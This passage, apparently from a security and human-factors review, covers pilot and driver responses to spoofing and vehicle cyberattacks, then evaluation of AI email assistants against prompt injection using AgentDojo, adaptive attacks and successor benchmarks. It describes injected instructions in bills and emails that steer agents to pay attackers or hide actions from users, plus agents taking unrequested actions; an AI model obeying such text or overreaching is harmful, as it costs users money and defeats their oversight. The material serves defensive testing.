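Pilots can find it harder to recognise GPS spoofing when nobody has told them what to look for. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three spoofing scenarios without warnings. The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. The most experienced group averaged 42.0 seconds and the beginners 52.3, but pilots who responded quickly did not always diagnose the problem correctly. All 30 seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed.

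The display affected what the pilots could discover. In one scenario, the main flight display led them towards the wrong airport. The map on a second screen still showed their true path, but the pilots spent most of their time looking at the main flight instruments. The study left out the backup systems and air traffic controllers that would normally help, so pilots might do better on real flights.

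Explaining an alert can make people trust it too much. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts from a program that detects attacks on drones. The program was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the program's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

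| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong first judgement when the program was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Always agreeing with the program would have scored 70%, and people with explanations did little better. The chatbot group gave up nearly all their correct judgements when the program disagreed, although they rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the evidence that the dashboard and chatbot differed is weaker than the evidence that explanations increased agreement. The participants were also reviewing past events, not flying drones.

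A simple instruction may be the most useful help for drivers. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* reports a test on a real road in which 50 people drove a medium-to-heavy vehicle and experienced an attack on its instrument panel. Drivers who knew nothing about the attack took an average of 30.29 seconds to react. Those who knew that one might happen took 16.12 seconds, and those who also had a basic procedure to follow took 7.53 seconds.

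All the drivers who had learned the procedure stopped. Ordinary drivers in that group needed 224 metres to do so, compared with 828 for those who knew nothing, and professional drivers needed 254 metres, compared with 520. These results are probably close to the best case, because the drivers were expecting trouble and had recently learned the procedure, which they might not remember two years later.

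Dashboard warnings worked less well than training in a simulator study by Parker, Zhang and colleagues, *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022). They divided 32 young drivers into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. About ten minutes of training made drivers much more likely to pull over, whereas drivers looked at the warnings but did not necessarily act on them. The wording of the warnings may partly explain this. For two of the three attacks, the warning said only that the driver might experience distraction or inconvenience. The warning for the most serious attack, in which the car kept changing lanes by itself, was the only one that told the driver to slow down and prepare to pull over.

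*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* also found that training improved drivers' attention and control, this time compared with a placebo course. Teaching people to be generally suspicious may be less helpful. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance*, a study of 32 air force officers supervising an unmanned ground vehicle, greater suspicion was associated with worse team performance. The suspicion may not have caused the poor performance, since a mission going badly could itself make officers suspicious.

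### Why handing over control can fail

A person can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first visible sign until the damage happens. A good display or a practised procedure can shorten the left-hand side, but sometimes not by enough. In the simulator test described in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the car asks the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit something. At 108 km/h, it covers 210 metres in that time. The drivers on the real road who knew nothing about the attack took 30.29 seconds to react, which is 909 metres at the same speed. A clear request to take over should get a faster response than a strange instrument panel, but an attacker may prevent the car from making the request.

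The driver also has to decide whether to take over, and the experiments show that either choice can be wrong. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had 38 people do a word puzzle while riding in a simulated automated car. In one trial, the turn signals failed with no alert. In another, a message on the screen demanded a £200 ransom. Six people took control after the silent failure and nine after the ransom message, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

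In this case, leaving the automation on was safer. The ransomware had not affected the automated driving, but one person took control and crashed 4.02 seconds after the message appeared. People who took over also steered less steadily than the automation did for those who left it on.

Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes simulated attacks on automated cars, including stickers on a stop sign and a bright light that blinded the car's sensor. Some drivers took over, but others left the automation on and had collisions. Drivers can hardly tell within a few seconds whether an attack has reached the car's steering system or only its message display. The car should show them which functions it can still perform safely, using a display that the compromised software does not control.

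Even a correct decision to take over carries some risk. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which used measurements from 41 drivers, drivers' mental state changes quickly in the first seconds after a handover, and the danger is higher than usual. A driver who was reading a moment ago has to work out where the other cars are while already steering.

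### What a safe automatic fallback must do

When there is too little time for a person to act, the system needs a fallback that starts and makes it safe even if nobody responds. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which drivers could lie back and sometimes sleep. The car returned the seat upright and asked the driver to take over within 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, and then the car stopped. On a real motorway, the car would need to leave the traffic lane before stopping.

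The fallback must not depend on whatever the attacker has compromised. A drone that responds to GPS spoofing by flying home using GPS may fly wherever the attacker wants. It needs another way to navigate, such as its camera, or it could land if the ground below is clear. Similarly, if the email assistant's software detects an attack, the program that pauses the assistant should not rely on the assistant's model to decide whether the pause is necessary.

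Passengers who cannot drive need a way to get help. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave 50 people simulated robotaxi rides. They rated how safe they felt on a five-point scale, averaging 3.78 on a normal ride, 2.64 when the taxi changed its route without explanation, and 2.29 when a ransom message locked its tablet. The emergency button was on the same tablet. A real robotaxi should have a separate physical button and a voice link to a person, so that passengers can ask for help when the screen fails.

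If a false signal is enough to trigger the fallback, an attacker could halt a whole fleet of taxis by sending that signal to all of them. Designers can require two independent sensors to agree before the fallback starts, although this may delay it in a real emergency. Once the car has stopped, it should stay stopped until someone has checked it. A person who then decides to drive can look around before moving off, which is much easier than taking over at 108 km/h.

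## Testing security and usability together

Designers need evidence that the email assistant's fixed limits, approval prompts and stop button work. Some testers should attack the assistant while others use it for ordinary work, because a defence can block attacks by making the assistant useless.

### A test plan for the email assistant

The designer needs ordinary tasks, such as paying the energy bill, and attacks hidden in emails, invitations and attachments. The test should also include chances to overreach, such as an offer of travel insurance that nobody requested. The work could go in this order:

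1. Run every ordinary task with no attack present.
2. Run the tasks again with the attacks in place.
3. Give skilled attackers a description of the defences and let them improve their attacks.
4. Ask ordinary users to supervise the assistant through the same tasks, with some attacks and overreach mixed in.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the model, the tools or the prompts change.

| Measure | What to count | How a design could improve it at the expense of another |
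|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | Refuse most requests, so fewer tasks get done |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Tasks with the right result, with and without attacks | Remove checks, so more attacks succeed |
| Overreach blocked | Unrequested actions that did not go ahead | Block necessary actions as well |
| Number of prompts | Decisions the user has to make per day | Allow more actions automatically, so more overreach goes ahead |
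| People's time | Minutes spent setting rules, answering prompts and repairing mistakes | Show less detail, so people understand less |
| People's understanding | Correct answers about what the assistant did and what it may do | Explain everything at length, so people spend more time |

A single combined score would hide these trade-offs between security and usability, since an assistant's speed could offset its leaks. Yan therefore reported blocked overreach and completed necessary actions side by side in the experiment on permission rules. The count of approvals that Kolluri and colleagues used also needs to be reported with a measure of task completion, because an agent that failed at everything would have a perfect score of zero.

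A good way to test users' understanding is to show them an email, ask what the assistant would do with it, and compare their answers with what the assistant does. Asking whether they feel in control is a poor test, because Yan's three groups felt about equally in control but blocked different amounts of overreach.

### How AgentDojo tests usefulness and security

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA, covers the first two steps of this plan. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it from simulated applications whose contents change as the agent works. In the banking setting, for example, a user task might be to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker's goal might be to send as much money as possible to another account. The benchmark places the attack in text that an outsider could plausibly have written, such as the bill itself.

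Ordinary code then compares the accounts before and after the run to check whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

Each user task runs with every attacker's goal in its setting, so 97 tasks produced 629 test cases in the first version. A later version, described in *SecOPD* (2026), has 949, of which 560 are in the setting with email, calendars and files. Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark reports two measures of usefulness:

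- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack.

The original definition of utility under attack excludes runs with harmful side effects. *SecOPD* uses a looser definition. If an agent pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker, the run counts as a success for both. Anyone comparing results should check which definition each one uses.

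The first results showed why security and usability should be measured together. A program that detected injections reduced the attack success rate to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the attack had fooled them. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent lacks ability. To check for this, testers can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and see whether it can complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this test as part of AgentDojo.

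The user in the benchmark makes one request and takes no further part, so nobody reads a prompt, notices a strange payment or presses a stop button. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who studied the 695 incidents, point out that agent safety benchmarks fix the user's role in this way. The benchmarks' scores cannot show what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, or whether anyone could undo the result.

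### Why attackers must adapt

AgentDojo comes with prewritten attacks, although its makers intended other researchers to add attacks aimed at particular defences. A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks by recognising their wording, but it might then miss attacks that are worded differently.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get forbidden output. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

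Their main method against agents was an automated search. A language model proposes attacks, the researchers' software scores each one against the defended system, and the model writes variations on the best. One defence repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text to keep the model focused on it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against this defence, but the search raised it above 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

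Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. So a test that uses only automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people would find.

These figures assume a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in tests against detectors, access to the detector's confidence scores, which a stranger sending emails would not have. They also didn't test any system like CaMeL, which limits what a misled model can do. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against filters and special training than against fixed limits.

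A smaller testing effort can still change a result. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks that government testers developed against one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the attacks on some of the email and calendar tasks and measured them on others, so the new attacks did not work only on the tasks used to develop them. The designer of the email assistant should also hold back some tasks for measuring attacks.

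### AgentDojo's successors

No single benchmark had replaced AgentDojo by late 2026, but several address its weaknesses. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan based on what it finds. These tasks are harder for defences that fix the plan in advance.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds adaptive attacks to both of these benchmarks. The attacker learns only whether an attack succeeded, and the software tries to improve the attack over six rounds. Against GPT-4o mini protected by the PIGuard filter, the success rate rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. PIGuard also reduced every model's ordinary task completion by a quarter to a half. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter with a stronger attacker and a different setup, so a test report should state what the attackers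 knew and how long they had.

Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini 87.5% of the time when the user made a request like "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. A company that tested its assistant only on precise requests would underestimate how often attacks succeed. CaMeL and another system that tracks the origin of data withstood the adaptive attacks best, although CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks than any other defence on four of the five models.

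The newest of these projects is a toolkit that turns existing tests of usefulness into tests of security, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, presented in November. It finds text that an outsider could have written, chooses a harmful goal, and improves the attack over as many as 12 rounds. Wang, Xiang and colleagues produced 183 attacks from three benchmarks. These are some of the results for a simulated personal assistant running on DeepSeek V4 Flash:

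| Defence | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Mark outside text as data | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Repeat the user's request | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| DRIFT: check actions against a plan and remove injections | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |

None of the eight defences tested was both secure and useful. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero warrants some caution, because the attacks could reach it only in limited ways. The results also depended on which model wrote the attacks. An OpenAI model often refused to write them and succeeded only 29% of the time, while three other models succeeded at least 50% of the time. A tester who uses a model that often refuses will therefore overestimate a product's security.

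The toolkit deliberately excludes some harmful data. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count it as an attack if an unrelated email changes the amount of an invoice, but they treat a supplier overcharging on its own invoice as ordinary manipulation, since the supplier has the right to set the amount. This is a sensible way to define prompt injection, but the designer of the email assistant needs separate tests for dishonest invoices.

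These benchmarks still have no human users. A public competition came a little closer by requiring attackers to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user, with no sign of it in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%), and every model failed at least once. The organisers plan to hold new rounds every quarter, which would help keep the benchmark up to date.

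### Three calculations for reading a result

#### A small success rate over many attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker makes 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 1 - 0.366 = 0.634$$

or about 63%. This assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance and that the attempts are independent, so one result does not affect the next. An attacker who learns from failures will do better.

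An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Repeating an attack raises the chance of success in the first case, but in the second, sending the same randomly chosen attack 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

NIST's tests show that the assumption can fail. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt at each goal had an independent 57% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have achieved all five goals within 25 attempts. The averages would be close to NIST's if, for example, four goals had a 71% chance per attempt and the fifth had none. Testers should therefore report each goal separately, especially because stealing a user's files does far more damage than sending a harmless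 email.

#### No successes in 300 trials

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 300 trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no successes:

$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true success rate could still be about 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of getting through. When no trial succeeds, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the upper bound on that rate. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

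This calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the check detects every success. The hardest condition to meet is that the attacks must be a random sample of those the system will face. In the test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, for example, 72 scenarios run ten times each produced no successes. If all 720 runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. Neither bound accounts for Rehberger's later attack.

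#### Discernment and caution

In Yan's experiment, participants who approved each action themselves blocked 59.6% of overreach and, by mistake, 5.9% of the required actions. Someone could block more overreach by judging better or just by refusing more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each action arouses some amount of suspicion, and that a person blocks the action if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how far apart the two kinds of action are on this scale:

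$$d' = z(0.596) - z(0.059) \approx 0.24 - (-1.56) = 1.8$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is zero. A person who blocked the same share of both kinds of action would have a sensitivity of zero, however large that share was. The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of action, is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.24 + (-1.56)\right) = 0.66$$

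A positive threshold means participants were reluctant to block. With the same sensitivity and a threshold of zero, they would have blocked about 82% of overreach, but also 18% of the required actions.

The group with an automatic reviewer blocked less overreach, 53.9%, but also only 3.1% of the required actions. This gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a threshold of 0.88. The lower figure for blocked overreach therefore seems to reflect greater reluctance to block, not worse judgement. (The reviewer made some of the decisions, so these numbers describe the reviewer and the people together.)

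The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of action. It also treats all participants as one person with one threshold, and its result depends on how the actions were labelled. Of the 34 people who approved each action themselves, 30 allowed the unrequested call to the airport, a call many users would welcome. Leaving out that action raises the group's blocking rate to 67.6% and its sensitivity to 2.0. Unless the same correction is made to both groups, this removes the difference between them. A difference of 0.2 is too small to decide between two designs.

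### Testing with real users

People in a security test should never risk their own money, accounts or private messages. Yan's simulation had no access to real accounts, and it used a fixed script instead of a live agent that might do something unexpected.

Before starting, Yan's participants read that the study was about working with an AI assistant, that it would record their responses without names or contact details, and that they could stop by closing the page. Yan worked without an institution and had no access to an ethics board, so nobody reviewed the study independently. A company that plans to deceive participants with false invoices should get an independent review first.

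Some deception is hard to avoid, because people who know that a test is about fraud will look for it. Researchers can truthfully say that they are studying how people use an assistant and will explain some details afterwards. At the end, they should identify the false messages, explain that these were designed to fool careful people, and let participants withdraw their data. The messages should not imitate a participant's own bank or relatives. People who have recently lost money to fraud may find even a simulated scam distressing, so the invitation should warn that some content may be upsetting.

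Participants with nothing at stake may be less careful than they would be at home. The researchers could offer a small bonus for handling the invented money well, then pay everyone the full amount. Too many attacks, however, make people unusually suspicious. In a more realistic test, one prompt in 50 might be harmful. At three prompts a day, each person would see fewer than two harmful prompts in four weeks, so the researchers would need about 180 people to observe 300 decisions about harmful prompts. A team that can't run a study that large can use a short test to compare designs, but should not use it to predict how attentive people will be after a month.

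Participants should resemble the people who will use the product. Excluding software workers, as Yan did, is a good start for a consumer product. But Yan recruited all the participants from an online testing service, which people who rarely use computers are unlikely to join. A team could find such people through libraries or community groups, and help them with the equipment but not with the decisions being tested.

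People with disabilities need to take part from the first prototypes, using their own equipment and settings. Comparing two account numbers is harder with a screen reader than by sight, because the user has to remember the first number while listening to the second. The assistant could instead say that the numbers differ and read out the digits that changed. Other participants can show whether the stop button works by keyboard, switch or voice, and whether a prompt expires before a person who types slowly can answer it. People with memory or learning difficulties need a consent form in plain language and should be able to bring someone they trust.

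When participants use assistive technology, researchers should pay them for any extra time and report their results separately. If five of 100 participants use screen readers and none of the five can find the stop button, the overall success rate could still be 95%.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who has to judge a finished system should ask its developer for:

- the threat model, with the test that covers each serious threat and a list of the threats that nobody tested
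- results with and without each defence for attack success, completed tasks and blocked overreach, all from the same version of the product
- the number of trials behind each rate, the result for each attacker's goal, and the upper bound wherever no attack succeeded
- a description of what the attackers knew, how long they had, and whether they included people and could adapt to the defences
- the number of prompts and the time they took, with the share of *harmful* requests that users approved
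- evidence that users understood what the assistant could do and managed to stop it, with separate results for non-experts and people with disabilities
- a record of a recovery exercise, in which someone withdrew the system's access and restored what it had changed
- the date of the last test and a list of everything that has changed since
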